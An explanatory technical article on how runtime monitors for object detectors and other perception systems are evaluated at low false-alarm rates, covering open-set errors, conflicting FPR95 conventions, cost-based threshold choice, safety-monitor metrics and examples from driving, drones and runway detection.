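# Evaluating Safety-Critical Perception at Low False-Alarm Rates

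## How a perception system accepts or rejects what it detects

A driverless car, warehouse robot or inspection drone acts on what its perception system detects. Some detections are wrong, so the system needs a way to choose which ones to act on. It usually gives each detection a score and compares the score with a fixed threshold. Engineers evaluate this method by counting how often it accepts correct detections and how often it accepts wrong ones. For safety, they care most about thresholds at which one of the two errors, rejecting a correct detection or accepting a wrong one, is very rare. Papers on the subject use the same words for opposite errors, so their results make sense only once the terms are defined.

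### Known objects, unknown objects and a sheep

Most of these reports come from an object detector, a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of detections. Each detection consists of a bounding box (a rectangle around part of the image), a class label such as "car" or "dog", and a confidence. For each detection, the network computes a raw number, called a logit, for every class on a fixed list. A normalising function converts the logits to confidences between 0 and 1, and the class with the highest confidence becomes the label. The classes on the list are the known classes, and the network was trained on labelled examples of them. An object of any other class is an unknown object for that detector.

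An open-set error is a detection that gives an unknown object the label of a known class. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) shows an example in a photograph of sheep. The detector, a standard model named Faster R-CNN, had classes for cows and horses but not for sheep. It drew boxes around the sheep and labelled them cow and horse, with confidences of 98%, 93% and 90%.

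If the detector had labelled a horse as a cow, that would be an ordinary misclassification, because "horse" is on its list of classes, and training on more pictures of horses might fix it. The list has no class for sheep, so any label for the sheep would have been wrong, and the 98% confidence gives no sign of the error.

To count these errors, Miller and colleagues match a detected box to an object when the area it shares with the object's true box, divided by the area the two boxes cover together, is at least 0.5. A detection is correct if it matches a known object and names its class. It is an open-set error if it matches an unknown object and gives it a known label. All other detections are closed-set errors, which include misclassified known objects, duplicate boxes on the same object, and boxes around background. An object that appeared unlabelled in the background of the training photographs,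 such as a lamp post, does not count as unknown, because the detector could have learned to ignore it. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) use a simpler definition and call every class outside the detector's list unknown.

A detector can also miss an unknown object entirely, because training teaches it to ignore whatever is not on its list. An ignored obstacle can be as dangerous as a mislabelled one. *NEST* (2026), a study of detectors with an extra "unknown" label, reports that in most of these misses the network places a good box around the object but drops it at the last step because "background" scores higher. Even with this label, the best method in *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) found only 39.2% of the unknown objects on COCO-Open, a test set with exhaustive labels for known and unknown objects. An uncertainty score cannot help with the rest because there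 is no detection to score.

### The threshold and its four outcomes

An uncertainty score is a number that the system uses to decide whether to trust a detection. The detector's own confidence takes the least computation. Other options include the entropy of the confidences, which measures how evenly they spread over the classes, and averages over several separately trained networks. The threshold is the score at which the system switches between accepting and rejecting. Papers differ on whether the system accepts or rejects detections that score above the threshold, but flipping the score's sign converts one convention to the other. In what follows, a high score means trust.

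A detector usually applies another cut-off before the trust threshold. It produces about a thousand candidate boxes per image and discards those with low confidence. According to Montoya and colleagues, developers usually set this first cut-off to the value that gives the best detection accuracy on known classes. Only the remaining boxes count as detections, and the trust threshold is applied to those.

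The same scheme works for whole images. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it doesn't. A monitor is a component that checks a perception model at run time and rejects inputs or outputs that appear unreliable. After a rejection, the system might reduce speed, hand control to a person or delete the detection.

Suppose a test run leaves 100 correct detections and 20 open-set errors, and the threshold is 0.8. (These numbers are invented.) Each detection ends in one of four cells:

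| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Open-set errors | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Each row gives two rates that sum to 100%. In the upper row, the acceptance rate is 85/100, or 85%, and the false rejection rate is 15%. In the lower row, the system accepts 4 of the 20 open-set errors, so the open-set error rate (OSR) is 20% and the rejection rate of unknowns is 80%. One rate from each row is therefore enough to determine all four, and the pair (OSR 20%, acceptance 85%) is the operating point of this threshold.

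Each rate is calculated from only one row. Testing twice as many sheep of the same kind would double the counts in the lower row but not change its percentages. An operating point therefore contains no information about prevalence, the share of all cases that are unknown or dangerous.

### From one threshold to a curve

Moving the threshold moves both rates together. A stricter setting rejects more open-set errors and loses more correct detections along with them. For the same invented test run:

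| Threshold | Correct detections accepted | Open-set errors accepted | Acceptance rate | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 85 | 4 | 85% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 95 | 10 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

With OSR on the horizontal axis and acceptance rate on the vertical axis, each row becomes a point. A threshold above every score accepts nothing and adds the point (0, 0). The line through these points is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A good score brings the curve close to the top left corner, where the system accepts every correct detection and no open-set errors. An uninformative score gives the diagonal, because any threshold accepts the same share of correct detections and open-set errors.

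The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly drawn correct detection scores higher than a randomly drawn open-set error. Each open-set error, taken in order from the highest score to the lowest, moves the curve one twentieth to the right, and the curve's height there is the share of correct detections with a higher score. The area is the average of these heights, which equals that probability. *In or Out?* (2023) defines AUROC in the same way for ID and OOD images and counts equal scores as half.

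The example has 100 × 20 = 2,000 pairs of one correct detection and one open-set error. The correct detection falls in a higher score band of the table in 1,640 pairs. Both fall in the same band in another 245 pairs, which count half, so the AUROC is 1,762.5 / 2,000, or 0.88. The area under the curve, with straight lines between its points, is also 0.88. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use in a car.

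### Two meanings of "false positive"

Textbooks label the axes of a ROC curve "false positive rate" and "true positive rate". These names depend on which group is called positive. The mathematics allows either choice, and two influential papers differ on it.

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a method that widens the gap between a classifier's confidence on familiar, or in-distribution (ID), images and its confidence on unfamiliar ones. The paper treats ID images as positives, so the true positive rate is the share of ID images the system accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images it accepts. The paper's main measure is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%, now commonly abbreviated to FPR95. Under this convention, the invented detector above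 has an FPR95 of 50%.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on an auxiliary set of unrelated examples to make them less confident on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The paper treats OOD inputs as positives because the monitor is meant to detect them. A true positive is therefore an OOD input that the monitor catches, and a false positive is a valid input that it rejects. FPR95 in this sense is the share of valid inputs that the system rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the same invented detector and scores, it is 40%.

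The two papers use FPR95 to measure different errors, so their similar results are easy to mistake for a replication. Both compare their method with the same simple baseline, the classifier's highest confidence, and test it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Liang and colleagues report a baseline FPR95 of 34.7% against one set of unfamiliar images, meaning that the monitor accepted about a third of those images. Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9%, averaged over several sets, meaning that the monitor rejected about a third of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

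AUROC doesn't show which group a paper treats as positive. Swapping the two groups and reversing the direction of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, because the same pairs of inputs are still ranked correctly.

### Translating between the conventions

Let A(t) be the acceptance rate at threshold t, and O(t) the open-set error rate. Under the Outlier Exposure convention the true positive rate is the share of unknowns that the system rejects, 1 − O(t). Setting this to 95% fixes O(t) at 5%. The false positive rate at that threshold is the share of valid inputs that the system rejects, 1 − A(t). Hence:

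acceptance rate at 5% OSR = 1 − FPR95 (Outlier Exposure sense)

In the example, 60% = 1 − 40%. This matters because Miller and colleagues report the left-hand side, which they call the "true positive rate at 5% OSR", while much of the work on whole images reports FPR95.

ODIN's FPR95, the value of O(t) where A(t) equals 95%, does not appear in the equation, and no formula converts it into Outlier Exposure's FPR95 without the rest of the curve. In research on autonomous ships, *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) reports both figures for the same models, and which one is larger depends on the model. A plain network trained on CIFAR-10 had an FPR95 of 51.70% in the ODIN sense and 30.84% in the Outlier Exposure sense, while a network that also trained on artificial outliers had 23.96% and 27.71%.

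The equation also holds only if both sides count the same units, and with object detectors they often do not. Miller and colleagues divide by correct detections on one side and by open-set errors on the other. Montoya and colleagues describe a common benchmark that treats every detection on the ID test images as correct, including misclassified ones, and every detection on the OOD images as wrong. Neither scheme counts unknown objects that the detector missed. On one of the benchmark's test sets, 59% of the images had no detections, so its FPR95 is computed from only the remaining 41%. Similarly, an OSR of 5% means 5% of the detector's open-set errors, not 5% of the unknown objects on the road. At that setting, a detector that makes 200 such errors lets ten through, and one that makes 20 lets one through. Miller and colleagues therefore report absolute counts beside their rates.

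Papers differ on whether ID or OOD inputs count as positive. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang et al., 2022), a benchmark for dozens of methods, treated ID inputs as positive, but the next version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), switched to OOD. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) follow ODIN's convention. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, calls OOD images positive but measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of the ID data is classified correctly. Read literally, that rate would always be 5%, because the false positives would be the remaining ID images, so the reported figure is presumably ODIN's measure.

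The term "false alarm" is also ambiguous. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) links it to unknowns that pass as valid, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues use it for valid inputs that the monitor rejects. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund found that some papers never state which class they call positive. Readers can avoid this ambiguity by checking whether the 95% refers to valid inputs or unknowns.

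A developer can find the threshold that accepts 95% of valid inputs using valid inputs alone. Finding the threshold that catches 95% of unknowns requires a sample of unknowns, and a different sample will generally give a different threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to evaluations that reset the threshold for each set of unfamiliar images, because a deployed system has to run on one threshold chosen in advance.

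The two conventions measure performance at opposite ends of the ROC curve. ODIN's FPR95 comes from the upper right, where the system accepts nearly all valid inputs but may also accept many unknowns. The Outlier Exposure figure comes from the lower left, where the system accepts very few unknowns but may also reject many valid inputs. A method can do well at one end and badly at the other. When Becktor and colleagues tested their method on photographs of textures and places, the places were harder by ODIN's measure (32.39% against 24.10%), while the textures were harder by the Outlier Exposure measure (31.52% against 25.33%).

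## What each kind of error costs, and where that puts the threshold

Which end of the ROC curve a developer should look at depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Accepting a wrong detection can cause a collision. For example, if a car accepts the label "plastic bag" for a rock, it may drive into the rock. Rejecting a correct detection can make the car brake hard in front of following traffic or stop unnecessarily. If the car only sounds an alarm, it may do so often enough that the driver switches the alarm off. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) likewise describes how confident errors create hazards and excessive caution reduces availability, the system's ability to do its job.

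The harm a rejection does depends on how the system responds to it. If the system slows down, a needless rejection mostly causes delay. If it deletes the detection, rejecting a correct detection of a pedestrian removes her from the list of things to avoid, so a supposedly cautious error can kill her. From here on, a rejection triggers a cautious action such as braking, unless stated otherwise.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), describes an emergency brake that relies on a simple laser sensor. The sensor can't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow a little. Stopping for every object it detects would badly reduce the car's availability. Telling the two apart requires a camera and a neural network, so the system has to decide when to trust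 the network.

### A crash in Tempe and a braking rule

On 18 March 2018 a test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It tracked her until the crash, labelling her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never predicted her path correctly. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking specifications. The system was designed to leave such situations to the human operator and not to use emergency braking only to make a crash less severe. The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

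Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes an earlier NTSB account in which Uber said it disabled emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance was also off whenever the test system was driving. In effect, Uber treated needless emergency braking as serious enough to rule out all emergency braking by the computer, and relied on a person to brake in real emergencies.

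The crash shows how developers who fear needless braking can remove the last protection against a miss. It is an imperfect example of a badly placed threshold, because the system also failed to predict the pedestrian's path and the NTSB faulted Uber's oversight of its operators.

US regulators have set limits on both kinds of error for ordinary new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking in May 2024 and revised parts of it that November, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Most manufacturers must comply from 1 September 2029, and small-volume ones a year later, according to the August 2026 text of eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

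To limit misses, the standard requires the car to stop short of a stationary vehicle from any test speed between 10 and 80 km/h without help from the driver, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. The car must also avoid hitting pedestrian mannequins. To limit false activations (false alarms by the braking system), a separate test requires automatic braking to add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. One test object is a steel plate of the kind that covers road works, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 mm thick. Cars can drive over it safely, but steel reflects radar well, so a crude system might mistake it for an obstacle.

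The standard also makes it harder for drivers who are tired of the alarm to disable the system. Manufacturers may not fit a control that puts the braking system in a mode that fails the tests, with exceptions for police vehicles, towing and some off-road driving. The system must return to its compliant default every time the car starts, unless the driver had left the car in low-range four-wheel drive.

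These are pass-or-fail tests in staged scenes on a dry track, without rain or fog. The 0.25 g limit restricts how hard a car may brake in those scenes when there is no hazard, but not how often it may brake needlessly on the road. Restricting that would take a limit per hour or per kilometre driven. A manufacturer still has to choose a threshold that trades missed hazards against needless braking.

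### The cheapest threshold

If a developer can put a relative price on the two errors, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Let π be the prevalence, here the share of all detections that are open-set errors. Let R be the share of those errors that the system rejects, and F the false rejection rate. A miss is an open-set error that the system accepts, and it costs C_miss. A needless rejection costs C_rej. The average cost per detection is then:

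cost = π × (1 − R) × C_miss + (1 − π) × F × C_rej

Making the threshold slightly stricter raises F by a small amount ΔF, which adds (1 − π) × C_rej × ΔF to the cost. It also raises R by ΔR, which subtracts π × C_miss × ΔR. The change lowers the total cost when ΔR/ΔF is greater than (C_rej × (1 − π)) / (C_miss × π).

With R on the vertical axis and F on the horizontal axis, ΔR/ΔF is the slope of the curve. (This is the ROC curve from the previous section with each rate replaced by its complement and the axes swapped, so low false rejection is now on the left instead of at the upper right.) The curve of a useful score starts steep and flattens out. The developer should therefore keep tightening the threshold until the slope has fallen to:

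slope = (C_rej × (1 − π)) / (C_miss × π)

Suppose the prevalence is 0.001 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless rejection. The slope is then 0.999 / (100 × 0.001), or about 10. Among 100,000 detections, 100 would be open-set errors and 99,900 would be correct. Raising the false rejection rate by one percentage point adds 999 needless rejections, which together are about as bad as ten misses. The stricter threshold is therefore worthwhile only if it catches at least ten more of the 100 errors. The curve is steep enough for that only near its left edge.

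The invented detector from the previous section can show how the best threshold changes with the cost of a miss. The table uses the detector's rates for the same 100,000 detections. Each needless rejection costs one unit, and the last three columns give the total cost when a miss costs 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units.

| Threshold | False rejection rate | Open-set errors rejected | Total cost, miss = 100 | Total cost, miss = 1,000 | Total cost, miss = 10,000 |
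|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (accepts all) | 0% | 0% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 50% | **9,995** | 54,995 | 504,995 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 80% | 16,985 | **34,985** | 214,985 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 95% | 40,460 | 44,960 | **89,960** |
| Above every score (rejects all) | 100% | 100% | 99,900 | 99,900 | 99,900 |

When a miss costs 100, the monitor is hardly worth having. The best threshold, 0.6, saves five units out of 10,000, and 4,995 of its 5,045 rejections are needless. A threshold of 0.9 gives the 5% OSR that some papers use for comparisons, but it costs about four times as much as having no monitor.

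Raising the cost of a miss moves the best point the other way. When a miss costs 1,000 units, the slope is about 1 and the best threshold is 0.8. At 10,000 units the slope is about 0.1, and it becomes worth rejecting 40% of correct detections to catch 95% of the errors. Knowing that a task is safety-critical therefore isn't enough to choose a threshold, because the danger may be rare as well as very expensive to miss. The choice depends on the product of prevalence and cost, and the higher that product, the more false rejections are worth tolerating to catch more errors.

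Taking the prevalence from the test data is an easy mistake to make. The invented test run had 20 open-set errors among 120 detections, a prevalence of one in six. With a miss cost of 100, the formula gives a slope of 0.05, which is flatter than any part of this detector's curve, so rejecting everything would minimize the expected cost. Test sets contain plenty of unknown objects because researchers need enough of them to measure R, so their share in a test set is a poor estimate of their share on a real road.

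The formula also assumes that costs simply add up and that every miss costs the same. Real curves can also be bumpy, with several points that have the right slope. In that case, it is safer to calculate the cost at each threshold, as in the table, and choose the threshold with the lowest cost.

### Fixing one error rate instead

Developers rarely know how common unknown objects will be on future roads, and they may not want to put a number on the harm from a collision. The Neyman-Pearson rule requires neither estimate. It caps one error rate and minimizes the other. With one score, the developer moves the threshold until the capped error rate reaches the cap. With several, the developer sets each score's threshold to reach the same cap, then picks the score with the lowest rate of the other error.

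Neyman and Pearson also proved that the best score under such a limit is the ratio of an input's probability among unknowns to its probability among valid inputs. Nobody can calculate that ratio for photographs of streets, so the uncertainty scores in use are attempts to approximate how it would rank them.

The two FPR95 conventions apply this rule to opposite kinds of error. For the invented detector, ODIN's 5% limit on false rejections gives a threshold of 0.6, and Outlier Exposure's 5% limit on accepted unknowns gives 0.9. Both papers use 5% by convention, not because of an analysis of the harm that errors cause on the road.

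Fixing a rate also implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a needless rejection, even if that judgment is never written down. At a prevalence of 0.001, the threshold of 0.9 is the best one in the table only if a miss is between roughly 1,700 and 12,000 times as bad as a needless rejection. The threshold of 0.6 is the best only if the ratio is between about 100 and 333. A developer who picks a fixed rate can run the slope formula backwards like this to find the implied ratio and consider whether they would defend it.

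The practical advantage of the rule is that the threshold meeting a fixed limit stays the same when unknown objects become more or less common, unlike the threshold that minimizes expected loss.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Error rates describe the monitor's decisions, while the costs come from what the vehicle does afterwards. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that connect them. Each requires a safety score and a mission score for what happens after a prediction:

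- Safety Gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it.
- Residual Hazard is the average safety score that perfect perception would achieve minus the average with the monitor.
- Availability Cost is the average mission score without the monitor minus the average with it.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor.

In the simplest version, an input scores 0 for safety if the model is wrong and the monitor accepts it, and 0 for the mission if the model is right and the monitor rejects it. Every other case scores 1. Let π now be the share of inputs on which the model is wrong, with R and F as before. Then:

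Safety Gain = π × R

Residual Hazard = π × (1 − R)

Availability Cost = (1 − π) × F

The average cost from the slope calculation is therefore Residual Hazard × C_miss plus Availability Cost × C_rej. Each of the three measures is a share of all inputs, so unlike R and F, it changes with prevalence.

The choice of score can completely change how a monitor is judged. Guerin and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with an emergency brake. The monitor checked each image for low contrast and compared detections between frames for consistency. If either check failed, the car stopped. Across 53 simulations, they disturbed the camera images with smoke, rain, sun flare, noise and other faults.

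The monitor looked good when evaluated frame by frame. Its Safety Gain was 0.187 and its Residual Hazard was 0.060, so it caught about three quarters of the detector's errors, and its Availability Cost was only 0.065. When the researchers measured accidents and driving time instead, the monitor prevented half of the accidents, which happened in 15% of the simulations without it, but it reduced availability by 80%.

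The gap arises because the simulated car stopped at the first alarm and stayed there for the rest of the run, so one early false alarm could lose most of the 220 frames. A real car could drive on after a false alarm and would lose less. The safety figure is also uncertain, since 15% of 53 simulations is about eight accidents, of which the monitor prevented four. But the experiment does show that a low false-alarm rate per frame can still mean a large loss per trip.

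A needless rejection can also be dangerous. In another of their tests, a drone that had lost its position looked for a place to land in a city, and a monitor checked each candidate zone for roads and buildings. If the monitor rejected every candidate, the drone cut its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.805 when judged on the individual zones, but 0.108 when judged on where the drone came down, because rejecting a good zone could mean losing the only safe one. For this drone, C_rej includes a risk to people on the ground.

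### A runway detector with three monitors

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied the three measures to a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The images came from LARD, a public dataset made largely with Google Earth Studio. They removed training images taken from outside the permitted approach path and trained YOLOv5-n, a small, fast detector, on 6,410 of the rest. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images, each showing exactly one of 79 other runways.

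A detection counted as correct only if the predicted box had an overlap score of at least 0.7 with the true box, where many papers use 0.5. A single missed or spurious box made the whole image count as an error. By this strict standard, the detector failed on 20.2% of the images.

The three monitors look for different kinds of trouble:

- The operating-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. It doesn't use the image.
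- The input monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model monitor looks inside the detector. It records which logits usually accompany correct detections and rejects an image when the logits fall outside those ranges.

Dario and colleagues describe Residual Hazard as a proportion of dangerous images, but their equations for it and the other two measures divide by all images. The last two columns below show rates within each group, obtained by dividing the results by the share of images with errors (20.2%) or without (79.8%).

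| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Erroneous images rejected | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, at an Availability Cost of about 0.3. The researchers stress that the monitors complement each other, and the combined Safety Gain is indeed close to the sum of the three separate ones. But the converted rates show that the operating-conditions and input monitors rejected erroneous images hardly more often than correct ones. Rejecting a random fifth of the images would have done nearly as well on this test set. Two random monitors would also complement each other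 in this way, because they would mostly reject different images.

These two monitors are designed to restrict the detector to the conditions it was built for, whether or not it succeeds outside them, rather than to predict its mistakes. The model monitor does target mistakes, and it caught as many as the input monitor with less than half the Availability Cost.

Whether all three monitors are worth using depends again on how bad each kind of error is and how often the detector fails. Compared with the model monitor alone, the full set adds 0.057 to Safety Gain and 0.245 to Availability Cost. With errors on a fifth of all images, the full set is worth using if a missed error is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a needless rejection, which seems easily true for a landing aircraft. If a better detector failed on one image in 1,000 and the monitors kept the same rates, a missed error would have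 to be about 1,100 times as bad.

In another experiment, the researchers added brightness changes, blur, fog and noise to the test images. The input monitor often reached a Residual Hazard of zero. With medium defocus blur, for example, it caught every error, for a Safety Gain of 0.421. Its Availability Cost was 0.579, and the two add up to 1, so it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare in practice. That may be reasonable, but a zero reached by rejecting every image doesn't measure how well the monitor can tell harmless images from harmful ones. The model monitor, by contrast, rejected too few images. Under the strongest noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor caught only about one in seventeen of those failures.

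Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use, but they don't compare it with a numerical requirement. They cite European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on the need to monitor for inputs unlike the training data, but report no maximum error rate from it. ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, doesn't appear to set one for perception monitors either. Under that standard, developers define how much remaining risk is acceptable and justify the figure. The 5% limit is therefore a research convention, and developers who choose a threshold to meet it would still have to explain in a safety case why 5% is enough.

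### Equal rates, unequal danger

So far, every miss has counted equally. Two detectors that each miss 5% of objects can pose different levels of danger if one misses parked cars 50 metres away in the next lane and the other misses cars 10 metres ahead. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) weights each error by the braking it would require.

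For a phantom, an object that the detector reports but that isn't there, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If v is the closing speed, d the distance and t the reaction time (0.3 seconds), the required deceleration is:

a = v² / (2 × (d − v × t))

A car closing at 8 m/s on a phantom 25 metres ahead would need to brake at about 1.4 m/s², which is gentle. The metric, False Speed Reduction, averages the required deceleration over the frames in which the phantom requires braking, then multiplies that average by the time the phantom lasts. One phantom in the data lasted 19 seconds and never required more than 1.6 m/s², yet its False Speed Reduction was 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

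For a missed object, they use the highest braking demand in any single frame, called the Maximum Deceleration Rate. It makes sense to treat missed objects differently from needless braking, because one bad moment is enough to cause a collision, while the nuisance of needless braking builds up over time.

Kaul and colleagues applied the metrics to three detection systems on two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. They called a miss critical if it required braking of at least 4 m/s² and a phantom critical if its False Speed Reduction was at least 2.5 m/s. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below these limits, so most of the errors in a plain count would have required little or no braking.

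The weighting also changed the order of the systems. For cars in nuScenes, CenterPoint produced 40,172 phantoms and AB3DMOT produced 36,239, but AB3DMOT's total False Speed Reduction was about 50% higher because its phantoms were worse on average. A third system, BEVFusion, which combines a camera with a laser scanner, had by far the lowest total for phantoms and the highest total braking demand from missed cars.

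That last result may partly reflect the familiar trade-off between the two errors. All three systems ran at a confidence threshold of 0.1, but their confidence scores aren't comparable, so the same threshold puts each system at a different operating point. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that one system is better regardless of threshold.

The metrics score only objects that could physically reach the car's path, but that check ignores lanes and road edges. For cars in nuScenes, about 90% of the "critical" misses were off the car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The largest False Speed Reduction was 200 m/s (720 km/h), more than any car could lose by braking, so the score is useful for ranking phantoms but doesn't predict how much a car would actually slow down. The metrics' developers recommend them for finding failures to examine and advise against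 using them to certify a system.

Braking demand also leaves out who gets hurt. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, weight each missed object by how close it is to a collision and how severe the collision would be. For pedestrians, they estimate severity with a statistical model of real accidents, in which the risk of death rises with the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. A weight like this could replace the single C_miss in the slope formula. The optimal threshold would then depend on speed, and a car with one fixed threshold would be too cautious on some roads and not cautious enough on others.

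## What average scores hide

The slope formula gives one point on the ROC curve, but papers that compare uncertainty scores often report AUROC, which averages over all thresholds. Two detectors can therefore have the same AUROC even if one of them is nearly useless at the threshold a car would use.

AUROC is the average height of the curve that plots the share of unknowns rejected against the false rejection rate. The average gives equal weight to every false rejection rate from 0 to 100%. Rates from 0 to 1% cover a hundredth of the horizontal axis, and the curve is never higher than 1, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. Rates from 50% to 100% can contribute up to 0.5, although nobody would want a car that rejects more than half of its correct detections.

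McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that correcting a single ranking mistake raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the mistake is in the ranking. A mistake here is two neighbours in the ranking, one from each group, that are in the wrong order, and correcting it means swapping them. With 100 correct detections and 20 open-set errors, for example, each swap adds 1/2,000. A swap far from any sensible threshold therefore raises AUROC as much as one at the threshold in use.

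### Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.90

Consider two invented detectors whose scores reject these shares of unknowns:

A rejects f^(1/9)

B rejects 5f until f reaches 20%, and everything after that

A's AUROC, the area under its curve, is 1 / (1 + 1/9), or 0.90. B's curve is a straight ramp followed by a flat top. The area under the ramp is 0.10 and the area under the flat top is 0.80, so B's AUROC is also 0.90.

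| False rejection rate | Unknowns rejected by A | Unknowns rejected by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 60% | 5% |
| 5% | 72% | 25% |
| 19% | 83% | 95% |
| 63% | 95% | 100% |

With A, nearly half of the unknowns look stranger than 99.9% of the valid inputs, but a few look entirely ordinary. With B, all the unknowns score among the lowest fifth of valid inputs, so none looks ordinary, but no group stands out as clearly as it does with A.

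A is far better when false rejections must be rare. At f = 1%, it catches 60% of unknowns and B catches 5%. But to catch 95% of unknowns, A has to reject 63% of valid inputs and B only 19%, so B is better when missed unknowns must be rare. The curves cross at about f = 16%, where both catch 82%.

The two versions of FPR95 also rank these detectors differently. In the ODIN sense, A is better because it accepts 28% of unknowns, while B accepts 75%. In the Outlier Exposure sense, B is better, with 19% to A's 63%. Two papers could test the same pair of detectors, both report "FPR95", and recommend different ones.

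With the losses assumed in the previous section, A is worth using and B is not. At a prevalence of 0.001, and with a miss 100 times as bad as a needless rejection, the best threshold is where the curve's slope is about 10. A's curve has that slope at f = 0.6%, where A catches 57% of unknowns. Without a monitor, the expected loss is 0.001 × 100 = 0.100 per input. A reduces it to about 0.049, of which 0.043 comes from the remaining misses and 0.006 from needless rejections. B's slope never exceeds 5, so using it at any threshold is worse than having no monitor.

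If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless rejection, the required slope falls to about 1 and B becomes the better detector. A's lowest expected loss is then 0.32 per input, at f = 8.5%, while B's is 0.20, at f = 20%, where it catches everything. At this prevalence, the two detectors break even when a miss is roughly 530 times as bad, but an AUROC of 0.90 doesn't show that the better choice depends on this ratio.

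A very high AUROC does guarantee something. The curve never falls as f increases, so if it is still low at some f, it must have been at least as low everywhere to the left, and the area has already lost that much. It follows that:

share of unknowns rejected at f ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / f

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.999 guarantees that the detector catches at least 90% of unknowns, and guaranteeing 95% would require an AUROC of 0.9995. An AUROC of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that the detector catches any, because a detector could score 0.99 by catching no unknowns at false-alarm rates up to 1% and all of them at higher rates.

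### A monitor for missed objects

Formulas can make any pair of curves cross, so we should also check whether AUROC hides differences in practice. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for CenterPoint, a 3D object detector that works from laser scans and is one of the systems that Kaul and colleagues tested. The monitor is meant to raise an alarm when CenterPoint has missed something.

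Since a missed object may leave no detection to score, TRIM uses the detector's internal activations. At three points in the network, it computes each channel's mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small second network takes these statistics from several successive frames and estimates the probability that the detector has missed an object in the latest one. Earlier monitors for laser-based detectors used one frame at a time, and Yatbaz and colleagues wanted to know whether using several helps.

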